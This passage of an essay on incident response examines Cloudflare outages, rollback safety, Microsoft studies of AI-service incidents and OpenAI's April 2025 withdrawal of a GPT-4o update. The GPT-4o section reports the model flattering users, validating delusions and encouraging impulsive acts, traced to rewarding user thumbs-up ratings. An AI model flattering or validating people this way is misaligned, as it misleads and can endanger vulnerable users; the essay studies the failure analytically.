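| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an earlier one |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files and confirm that an old file works |
| 14:30 | Staff have sent the old file to the whole network, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

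Elsewhere in the postmortem, Cloudflare put the first failures at 11:20. Outside measurements in ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025) show services failing from about 11:30, which fits the later time better. Cloudflare has since said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, although its timeline shows about three hours between the first errors and the recovery of most traffic.

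### Why staff suspected an attack

Automatic tests found the problem within about three minutes, and sending out the old file took about six. The engineers spent most of the time in between on diagnosis, partly because the fault kept coming and going, which internal errors rarely do. They were changing the database one part at a time. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a part they had already changed and a good one otherwise, so the network could fail or recover every five minutes. Once the change had reached the whole database, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

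An intermittent fault also makes a mitigation hard to judge. If an engineer had limited some accounts just before a good file arrived, the limit would have seemed to work. The operators Bainbridge described had a similar difficulty when they could not tell whether a reading reflected a fault in the plant or their own last adjustment. At Cloudflare, the difficulty came from the gradual release, a practice meant to make changes safer, and not from a lack of skill.

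Two other things made staff suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, where customers check for outages, went down at the same time. Cloudflare hosts that page entirely outside its own network, so some staff thought an attacker might be targeting both, but the timing was a coincidence. There had also been a recent series of very large attacks, and staff worried in the internal chat room that this was another.

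Like the controllers in Edmonton who misread the alarms from the Michigan pipeline, Cloudflare's staff had fitted ambiguous signs to a problem they already knew, but they had better reasons for their mistake and corrected it sooner. At 13:05, more than half an hour before they were confident about the file, they moved two services to an earlier version of the failing software. That version had the same problem but was less affected by it, so this first rollback reduced the harm without ending it.

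### How Cloudflare restored a good file

The engineers stopped the production and distribution of new feature files, put an earlier file into the distribution queue by hand and forced the traffic-routing software to restart. They needed to stop new files first because another bad one could otherwise have replaced the good file within minutes. They also checked that the earlier file worked before sending it everywhere.

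The engineers had good reason to trust the earlier file, because it had worked before the database change and the software that read it was still the same. Using it would probably only leave the bot detector slightly out of date. The engineers could also get traffic moving without reversing the database change, so they did not have to find out first what else depended on the new permissions.

As Cloudflare recovered, many customers tried to log in to its control panel at once, and the backlog made it hard to use from about 14:40 until 15:30, when staff added capacity. Staff were also restarting other services that had got into a bad state during the outage, which took until 17:06.

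### An emergency switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, which affected about 28 per cent of its web traffic for 25 minutes. This time the cause was a kill switch, which lets engineers turn off a faulty rule across the whole network within seconds.

To protect customers against a newly discovered weakness in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, the engineers increased how much of each request Cloudflare's firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount and was not needed at the time, so the engineers turned it off with the kill switch.

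Cloudflare (2025) reported that its staff had used the switch several times before and followed the written procedure, but had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped that second set. A later step in the program then tried to read the results of the skipped rules, found none and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for many years.

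| Time (UTC) | What happened on 5 December |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers turn off the testing tool |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead staff to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

Practice with the switch did not protect the engineers because they had only used it on other kinds of rule. Pilots in the simulator experiments also coped less well with emergencies in an unfamiliar form. But Cloudflare's staff used the switch correctly, and the bug was in an untested part of the software. They would probably have found it if they had tried the switch on one rule of every type in a test environment.

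Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, still defends kill switches, because systems will always behave in unexpected ways and engineers can respond better if they have many ways to change a running system. But every safety feature also makes the system more complex, which adds new ways for it to fail.

### Emergency access that staff rarely used

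An earlier Cloudflare outage gives clearer evidence that people were no longer ready. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how a new firewall rule used up the processing power of machines across the network and stopped most traffic for 27 minutes. Here too, staff first wondered whether they were under attack. By 14:00 UTC they had identified the firewall as the cause, and at 14:02 someone proposed a "global terminate", which would turn the firewall off worldwide.

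Cloudflare's staff needed five minutes to turn off the firewall. They normally logged in to their internal tools through the company's own network, which was failing, so they had to rely on a bypass they seldom used. A security feature had also cancelled some engineers' access because they had not used the internal control panel often enough. A team member turned off the firewall at 14:07, and traffic returned to normal within two minutes. The ordinary rollback would have been slower because it required engineers to build the complete firewall software twice.

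Graham-Cumming listed the staff's lack of training on the bypass among the things that had gone wrong. Companies seldom admit to such a lack of training in a postmortem, and it is close to what Bainbridge predicted. Some engineers had also lost their access because they had not used it, a problem Bainbridge had no reason to consider in a plant with wall-mounted controls.

The access problem came back six years later. In *Code Orange* (2025), its plan after the November and December outages, Cloudflare acknowledged that both repairs had taken too long. Its security systems had again kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems had failed along with the network they were supposed to help repair. These obstacles may explain part of the 21 minutes between the alerts and the repair on 5 December, since Cloudflare also said that staff had identified the problem shortly after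 making the change. The company promised more frequent training exercises, so it had presumably held some before, but it did not say whether they had covered emergency access.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* follow-up in 2026 reported that only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, and only for some tools. Engineers had since built backup access to 18 important services. On 7 April 2026, after some smaller exercises, more than 200 staff took part in a drill. Cloudflare did not publish the results, such as how long staff took to gain access, so it is hard to judge how much their readiness improved.

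Cloudflare also automated the repair that its staff had made by hand in November. If the software receives a feature file it cannot read, it should now keep using the old one. Most changes to settings now reach the network gradually, and automatic checks can reverse them. This should prevent many outages, but if Bainbridge is right, engineers will have fewer faults to practise on, and those faults will be more unusual.

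### When it is safe to go back

*Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, sets out the conditions for a safe rollback. Moving between two versions of a program can cause a failure even if each works on its own. The most common cause is a change in how programs write data for one another. Once a new version starts compressing the files it saves, for example, the old version cannot read them, and a rollback will break the service.

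Changing a single number can break connections between servers during a rollout. Suppose that servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and close the connection if a signal is late. If an engineer raises the interval to ten seconds, servers with the old version will keep cutting off those with the new one until they are all updated.

Amazon's engineers avoid this by splitting such a change in two. They first update every server to read both the old and the new format while still writing the old one. After checking each server individually and usually waiting a few days, they switch the servers to writing the new format. They can safely reverse this second step because every server can read both formats, but they can no longer return to the version before the first step. If they roll back, they change the programs that write the data before the programs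 that read it.

Knight's reused flag was a change of this type. Under AWS's method, the firm would have removed Power Peg from all eight servers, checked each one and waited before accepting any flagged orders. To roll back on the morning of 1 August, its staff would have stopped the flagged orders before changing the router. Instead, they changed the router without stopping those orders.

Amazon also rehearses the rollback itself. In a test environment, engineers install the new version on about half of the servers and then on the rest, then roll back in the same stages while simulated traffic runs. One such test missed an error because the environment had only one server for each service, so the two versions never ran side by side. At Knight, a rehearsal with flagged orders would probably have set off Power Peg before any money was at stake.

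Even a careful gradual release cannot test code that never runs. *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Google's report on a failure of its cloud services in June 2025. Google had released a new feature region by region, but the faulty part needed a particular policy change to trigger it, and no such change occurred during the release. Google's engineers had built in a "red button" that could turn off this part alone. With such a control, engineers don't have to decide whether the whole previous version is still safe, but they do have to test the control as well.

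The same conditions should apply to a deployed model. Its old weights performed well with the system prompt, settings and serving software then in use. If engineers have since rewritten the prompt to suit a newer model, restoring the old weights alone creates a combination that nobody has evaluated. Engineers may also find it harder to tell which version was good. Cloudflare's engineers could see errors fall when they restored the right file, but engineers can't tell from an error count whether a chatbot's judgement has improved.

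## What studies of many incidents show about detection and repair

The failures at Knight and Cloudflare are well known because they were large and unusual, so they are a poor guide to ordinary incidents. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, keeps a database of incidents in AI services and many others. People, rather than monitoring software, notice a larger share of the faults in AI services than in the other services, and repairs take longer. Engineers roll back changes fairly often, so Bainbridge's argument applies better to finding out what went wrong than to the rollback itself.

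### What Microsoft's researchers counted

For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected closed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. They counted an incident as AI-related if it belonged to a service such as Azure OpenAI or had a word such as "GPT" in its title. This gave them hundreds of thousands of incidents, and they took the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services for comparison.

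The analysis of symptoms, causes and fixes covered a much smaller set of severe incidents, each with a detailed account of its cause, and left out false alarms. Two researchers sorted the incidents by hand and agreed closely, at about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The exact number of incidents is secret under Microsoft's policy, so readers cannot work out how much chance could have affected the percentages.

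Of the severe AI incidents, 49.8 per cent made a service slow or unreliable, and 35.7 per cent were failures to deploy a model, fine-tune it or supply the machines it needed. In the remaining 14.5 per cent, the system appeared to work but gave poor answers, or its content filter passed harmful text or blocked harmless text. Most severe failures of AI services are therefore of a kind that any cloud service can have.

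### Who notices a fault

People detected 38.3 per cent of the AI incidents and 13.7 per cent of other incidents. Chen and colleagues counted engineers and customers together, so these percentages do not show how often Microsoft relied on complaints to detect incidents, as Anthropic did for some faults in Claude.

One explanation is that software can count errors but has trouble recognising a bad answer. If bad answers are about as common among all AI incidents as among the severe ones, people must also have detected many ordinary faults, so this can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also found a lack of monitors. AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, while other services had about 74. Engineers had adapted many of the AI services' monitors from other kinds of service, and 45.9 per cent of the AI services were still in development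 or preview. The gap may therefore shrink as the services mature. The researchers did not compare them with equally new services of other kinds, which would help to settle this.

The monitors also raised more false alarms in AI services, where 11.0 per cent of the incidents they reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8 per cent in other services. One monitor, for example, raises an alarm when more than 4 per cent of calls to a service fail within an hour. If engineers lowered that limit, they would learn of real faults sooner but also investigate more harmless blips. People's reports on AI services were more reliable than the monitors', with 6.6 per cent false alarms, but in other services the monitors were slightly more reliable than people.

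A later Microsoft study suggests that detection may have improved. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, reviewed 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. Monitors detected about 74 per cent of them, leaving people to detect the rest. But the study covered only severe incidents on one platform, and most were easy for software to detect. In about 74 per cent, the server returned a general error code, and about 60 per cent were failures of the inference engine, the program that runs the model. A fault in a model that few customers use can still go unnoticed for longer because it produces few errors.

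### Why repairs take longer

AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as other incidents on average (1.12 time units compared with 0.65). Microsoft did not disclose the length of a unit, so only the ratio is meaningful, and the paper elsewhere gives it as 1.83 without explaining the difference. The averages include minor incidents, which took longest because engineers could leave them open. However, AI incidents took longer at every level of severity and with every type of fix, so a different mix of incidents can't explain the whole gap.

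Some incidents go to the wrong team first and have to be transferred. A monitor can include the name of the failing service in its report, and 9.3 per cent of the AI incidents that monitors detected were transferred, compared with 14.3 per cent of those that people reported. Chen and colleagues cited these transfers as one reason for the longer repairs. But the rates differ by only about five percentage points, so transfers probably explain little of the delay unless each one takes a very long time.

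Engineers also finished sooner when they had a troubleshooting guide, and monitors often include a link to one in their alerts. In one case, the information attached to an alert showed at once that an application's secret keys had expired. Guides probably help, but engineers can write them only for foreseen faults, which are likely to be easier anyway. Bainbridge made the same point about written procedures in process plants.

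The cause of a bad answer is often hard to find because it may be faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service. For example, a worn-out graphics chip can make a model produce gibberish, and an engineer who suspects the latest update could restore the old version without fixing the problem.

### What engineers did to end severe incidents

Chen and colleagues sorted the severe AI incidents by the action that ended the harm, which was often a temporary measure.

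| How the incident ended | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised fix | 22.4% | Engineers block a user who has got round a limit |
| Recovery without a repair | 19.7% | The system tries again and succeeds |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Engineers restore an earlier inference engine |
| Change to settings | 13.0% | Engineers allow more time before a request fails |
| Infrastructure repair | 12.1% | Engineers add machines or redirect traffic |
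| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% | A customer rewrites a prompt |
| New code | 7.6% | Engineers remove hidden characters from requests |

Infrastructure faults caused 27.2 per cent of the incidents, wrong settings 24.5 per cent, code bugs 21.5 per cent, customers' misuse 14.1 per cent, and operating mistakes, such as letting a password expire, 12.7 per cent. The researchers did not publish a table that matches causes with fixes, but the totals show that engineers often left the cause in place at first. Even if every piece of new code repaired a bug, engineers must have used some other method to end about two thirds of the incidents caused by bugs.

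The researchers said that on-call engineers favour quick methods such as rollback because of tight deadlines. Rollback is quicker because the previous version already exists and has usually worked, whereas engineers have to design, test and release new code. Rollback came only third in the table, partly because it needs an update to undo. Infrastructure faults and customers' misuse together caused 41.3 per cent of the incidents, and many of these probably had nothing to do with an update. Changes to settings caused 6.4 per cent of incidents and rollbacks of settings ended 6.3 per cent, but these may not have been the same incidents.

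In Microsoft's other services, engineers ended 54.7 per cent of incidents with an improvised fix, and these fixes were quicker than any type of AI repair. The researchers concluded that AI services need more complicated repairs. Engineers may also improvise better on older services because they know them better. The records do not show each engineer's experience, so researchers cannot use them to separate these explanations.

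About 28 per cent of the severe incidents on the platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied needed an urgent software patch. In many of the others, engineers sent traffic elsewhere, moved work between machines or added capacity. These actions can restore a service before anyone knows what went wrong, so a short repair time doesn't show that the engineers diagnosed the problem quickly.

### Volunteers who had to find the fault themselves

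In *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004) recorded every command that 21 volunteers typed while running a test auction website, to see how people diagnose problems. The volunteers were 14 graduate students, five professional programmers and two members of a university's computing staff. Five of the 21 counted as experts because of their experience running computer systems. Each volunteer received a diagram of the system, written instructions and a live display of how many requests it was handling.

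The volunteers made 42 mistakes in 43 sessions. In 27 sessions they did planned maintenance, such as moving the database to a faster machine. Mistakes were common even in these sessions, although the volunteers knew exactly what they had to achieve. Only two of the 14 people who added a server did so without a configuration mistake or needless disruption. Five others shut down both web servers at once, which took the whole site offline.

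In the other 16 sessions, the researchers caused a fault and asked the volunteers to find and repair it. Only seven of these attempts led to a correct diagnosis:

- All four volunteers whose application servers had frozen found the fault and repaired it, in an hour and a half on average.
- Two of the eight whose web server had crashed worked out what was wrong and repaired it. The researchers had altered a settings file so that the server would crash again on restarting.
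- One of four experts found a failing disk in the database machine, in 34 minutes. The other three had not found it after two hours on average.

Some volunteers made the crash worse by following error messages literally. One message suggested raising a limit because the server seemed busy, and they raised it without asking whether a lack of capacity was the real problem. When the disk was failing, two experts concluded that the network was at fault. The experts' earlier guesses included an attack, which Cloudflare's staff also suspected in 2025. Two experts saw messages about the disk in a log and ignored them.

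These volunteers had never run the site, so the experiment cannot show whether they had lost any skill through disuse. It also overstates the difficulty for engineers who have built a service themselves. But it shows that general expertise is often not enough to diagnose an unfamiliar system, even with plenty of time.

Nagaraja and colleagues then built a system that tests an operator's work on an isolated part of the service, using copies of real traffic, before it affects users. They estimated that it would have caught 28 of the 42 mistakes. The mistakes it would have missed included unnecessary restarts and hardware replacements. These can leave every part working without fixing the original fault, so an operator's work can pass this kind of test even when they have repaired the wrong thing.

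Later experiments with a similar aim had better results. *Barricade defending systems against operator mistakes* describes 64 sessions with 20 volunteers, in which a system designed to confine mistakes to isolated machines contained 75 of the 82 that occurred. This protects users from a bad repair, but they still have to wait until the problem is fixed correctly.

### What automation does during software incidents

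Automation can also affect an incident in several ways at once. The 189 reports that Nash reviewed came from the Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public reports of software failures. She searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing", which left 459 reports, and chose the 189 from those. For each, she recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it, and whether a person had to intervene.

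She found that automation often played several competing roles in incidents. In Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, for example, automatic alerts detected a problem that an emergency switch had triggered. An engineer in that position has to trust one automatic system while suspecting that another is at fault.

The Microsoft figures fit her finding that people had to intervene in three quarters of these incidents, because only 19.7 per cent of the severe AI incidents ended without a repair. But neither sample includes faults that software corrected before anyone recorded them.

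Near misses are also scarce in the VOID. According to InfoQ, the database's researchers suggested that near misses are harder to detect, that companies often don't start a formal incident process for them, and that publishing them can harm a company's reputation. If an engineer notices a bad update and withdraws it within two minutes, there will probably be no public record of it, which makes successful rollbacks look rarer than they are.

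Newer collections of public reports have the same limitation. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) uses reports from Microsoft, Google, GitHub and the software company Atlassian to test whether AI models can predict the cause of an incident and its fix. It lists start times for 950 incidents and mitigations for 832 of them, but readers can't tell from these how often engineers avoid an incident by withdrawing a change early.

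### Do routine rollbacks keep engineers in practice?

Software teams release changes constantly and roll back the ones that fail. If engineers roll back updates every week, they get regular practice, so Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they rarely use does not apply to rollback.

The evidence partly supports this objection. Rollbacks ended about one in seven severe AI incidents at Microsoft. The company recorded several thousand AI-related incidents a month on average, though most were minor. Software changes are also a leading cause of failures in complex systems, according to *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, which examines 348 reports from the VOID. Engineers should therefore have many occasions to undo a change.

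The objection is convincing when an engineer knows which change to undo. If errors rise a minute after she releases an update, she can restore the previous version with a familiar tool and watch the errors fall, with little need to understand what went wrong. But she gets no practice at this when a canary release restores the old version automatically, so better automation may eventually make manual rollbacks rare too.

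The argument is much less convincing when nobody knows which change is responsible, or whether a change is responsible at all. In November 2025, Cloudflare's staff took two hours to discover that they should send out the old feature file, and then about six minutes to do it. Similarly, the volunteers whose web server had crashed could probably have repaired it quickly by restoring the earlier settings file. Most of them never worked out that the current one was the problem, so more practice at restoring files would not have helped them.

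Most incidents don't end in a rollback, so engineers at a large company also get practice in diagnosis. That practice is a better reason to doubt Bainbridge than the frequency of rollbacks. But an engineer who often deals with overloaded servers may learn little about why a model has started giving worse answers. Similarly, pilots coped less well with emergencies they had practised when those emergencies came unexpectedly.

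Company-wide totals also don't show how much practice each person gets. If a thousand engineers perform a thousand rollbacks a year, they average one each, but a few specialists may do most of them. To test Bainbridge's argument properly, researchers would need to know how often each responder had handled a similar fault, and how long they took to identify the cause and, separately, to carry out the repair. The Microsoft study combines these two periods into a single time to mitigate, so a longer time could come from inexperience, poor monitoring or the wait for extra machines.

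Written accounts often leave out how people reached a diagnosis. In Google's podcast *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash recalled a conference speaker who said his team had "stumbled upon" several solutions. When she asked how, he answered in effect that some very capable people had worked them out. Her example shows how easily an account of an incident can omit the skill that resolved it. Nash argues that companies will need more such experts as they use more AI, though her example doesn't prove this.

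Rolling back ordinary software also only partly prepares engineers for rolling back a model because of its behaviour. They usually roll back ordinary software because it crashes, slows down or returns errors, but someone has to judge that a model's answers have become worse before anyone considers restoring the old version.

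## The rollback of a flattering version of GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but the company released it because it did well in evaluations and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Once OpenAI decided to withdraw the update, its engineers restored the earlier version in about a day, which was less time than they had taken to recognise that they should.

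AI researchers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that the new version, besides flattering people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some results were silly, such as praise for a café serving soggy cereal, but others were alarming. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT congratulated a user on speaking the truth after the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published on 29 April, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It published a longer account on 2 May.

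### How several good changes made a bad update

The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

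The company did not publish the weights it gave to each signal, but an example with invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer three points above a flattering one, while the new user ratings and another change each favour the flattering answer by two points. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores one point higher, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem. With both, the flattering answer scores one point higher, and training then makes flattery more likely.

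*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), supports OpenAI's explanation. Based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, it reports that the company's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The role of memory is less certain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

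### What the checks could detect

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested these on some users. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

| Check before launch | What it could detect | Result for the April update |
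|---|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of tasks | Weaker mathematics, coding or general chat | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, along with bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Answers that users disliked, or a fall in use | Users seemed to like it |
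| Conversations with expert testers | Anything that seemed wrong to an experienced person | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

The A/B test was a particularly weak check for flattery. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings partly to train the model and partly to judge it, so learning to please people would itself improve the model's test results.

OpenAI knew about the problem of sycophancy but had no test for it. It had already ruled out sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and others were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law also points to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that month,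 though more time would have helped only if staff had used it to test for sycophancy.

### Why the testers' doubts did not stop the launch

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers objected. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

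Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack without recording it in the formal review. If so, the company had a more specific warning than its postmortem suggests, and the launch is harder to defend.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

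The testers were in much the same position as the monitor in Bainbridge's argument, who has to judge a computer that supposedly makes better decisions. OpenAI presumably relies on A/B tests because a few employees' impressions are a poor guide to what hundreds of millions of people want. When the A/B results conflicted with the testers' impressions, the testers had no other evidence to offer.

But Bainbridge's monitor and computer judged the same thing, while OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the answers and its testers judged whether the model behaved as it should. A good result on one was no reason to dismiss a bad result on the other, so the testers' task was not impossible in Bainbridge's sense.

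Bainbridge also pointed out that a person monitoring a system needs to know what correct behaviour looks like, which requires either special training or special displays. OpenAI described its testers as experienced model designers who had absorbed the Model Spec, which is equivalent to the training, but they had nothing like a special display, such as a sycophancy score to consider alongside the other results.

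Skill decay does not explain the decision either, because the testers spent a lot of time with every new model and noticed that something was wrong with this one. The failure is closer to the deference that Gan and Gan distinguished from lost skill, except that here the people deciding on the launch deferred to the numbers.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching despite its testers' doubts, since letting any uneasy tester stop a launch would sometimes block good updates. The company has not published how often its testers had disliked a version that turned out to be fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight their doubts deserved at the time. But OpenAI could have delayed the update until a sycophancy evaluation was ready. Work on such evaluations had already begun, and waiting would have done little harm because users already had a working model.

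### From the first complaints to the rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and users soon complain of flattery |
| By Saturday 26 April | Chief executive Sam Altman concedes that the model flatters too much |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and changes the system prompt late that night |
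| Monday 28 April | Engineers begin the rollback, and staff meet to look for the cause |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version by morning and paying users by the end of the day |

*OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix. He had therefore noticed the fault at least a day before the company decided to withdraw the update.

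OpenAI spent that weekend monitoring usage, internal signals and feedback. Some delay was sensible, because the loudest critics may not have been typical users and the A/B test had gone well. But the complaints matched what the testers had felt before the launch, which was a reason to act sooner.

### What the new system prompt could and could not mend

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because its engineers could do so quickly, without moving a different set of weights onto the servers.

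*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the two prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

A prompt can discourage flattery, but it doesn't change the weights that make flattery likely. The former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin made this point during the incident, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged that prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. OpenAI said Sunday's prompt change reduced much of the harm, but it published no measurements. The rollback began so soon afterwards that users had little chance to judge the new prompt by itself.

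The prompt change also misled people about the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that the company had found an antidote. Willison at first blamed the line about matching the user's vibe. OpenAI later confirmed that this line was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

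This mistake probably did little harm because the engineers did more than change the prompt. If they had trusted the apparent diagnosis, they might have left the flattering weights in use.

### Who noticed, and how prepared they were

No automatic check is known to have detected the problem. Testers sensed it before the launch and users recognised it afterwards, much as people detected many of Microsoft's AI incidents. The responders also knew from the start which update to undo, an advantage Cloudflare's engineers lacked in November 2025.

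There is little evidence about how much practice the staff had at handling rollbacks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe staff gathering on the Monday in an "impromptu war room", which suggests that they were not following a rehearsed plan. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking that they had to solve the problem very quickly. Neither detail shows whether the engineers who carried out the rollback had done one before.

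Whatever their experience, OpenAI's staff seem to have managed the rollback well, and the company reported no new fault from it. They changed the prompt about three days after the release began and restored the old version for everyone after about five. More practice at rollbacks might have shortened the final step by some hours, but a different decision before the launch would have avoided the need for a rollback.

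### The earlier version was flattering too

OpenAI went back to a version called GG, released in late March. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Altman had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery and left some in place, although OpenAI called the restored version more balanced.

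Signs of trouble had appeared in March, before HH, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling e-mails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked some senior staff to look into the e-mails. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how common such exchanges were.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some of these cases fell outside the few days of the April update, and they cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

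Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and HH came close to doing so. Its flattery was so absurd that users mocked it at once. GG's flattery was milder and easier to miss, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

This limits the credit OpenAI deserves for a quick reversal, but it does deserve some. The company withdrew the newest model of a popular product within days. Three days later it published an account admitting that it had overruled its own testers, which its first account had left out. Few companies include such a detail in a postmortem. Georgetown Law still wanted to know who had approved the launch.

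### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and there is good evidence that it did. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

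These figures come from OpenAI, which had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the test relied on a similar score, it may overstate the improvement. But outside researchers have found progress too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that two universities found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o, and that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged delusions and dependence less.

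The launch process had also left out emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers a model launched in October 2025, includes it among its new evaluation sets.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates. A user's post on its forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes the company's notice that it was making GPT-5 slightly warmer and that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI had released the April update without a proactive announcement or a test for sycophancy. It seems to have kept announcing small updates, since its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a minor change in response style in May 2026.

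OpenAI's most important promise was to block a launch over a behaviour problem even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. That promise is also the hardest to check. A published score shows that the company now measures sycophancy, but it doesn't show what the company would do if testers noticed a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

The pressure to keep users returning, which contributed to the April decision, has continued. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people got what they came for, but that it still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. HH had done well on that kind of measure. In October 2025 Turley sent staff a link to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

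### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

Users forced another reversal a few months later, this time because they wanted the old model back. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, recorded complaints from people who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play or emotional nuance and found that GPT-5 felt different.

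Altman announced the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and he promised plenty of notice before any future removal. The reversal was probably easier than the one in April because OpenAI had kept GPT-4o running for outside developers and could offer it as an option without taking GPT-5 away from anyone.

Complaints are therefore an ambiguous guide to whether a rollback is needed. In April, users objected to a model that flattered them too much, but in August many objected to losing a model that OpenAI had measured as more sycophantic than its replacement. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to the new model and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth, so those who objected were not necessarily asking for flattery.

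OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving users 15 days' notice. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

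## Two periods of degraded Claude output, 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse. Unlike OpenAI's staff, who knew which update had made GPT-4o flatter people, Anthropic's engineers did not at first know the cause. Each time they eventually found three separate faults whose effects overlapped. Undoing a faulty change usually took little work once they had identified it, but two of the six faults lasted about a month.

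| Fault | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
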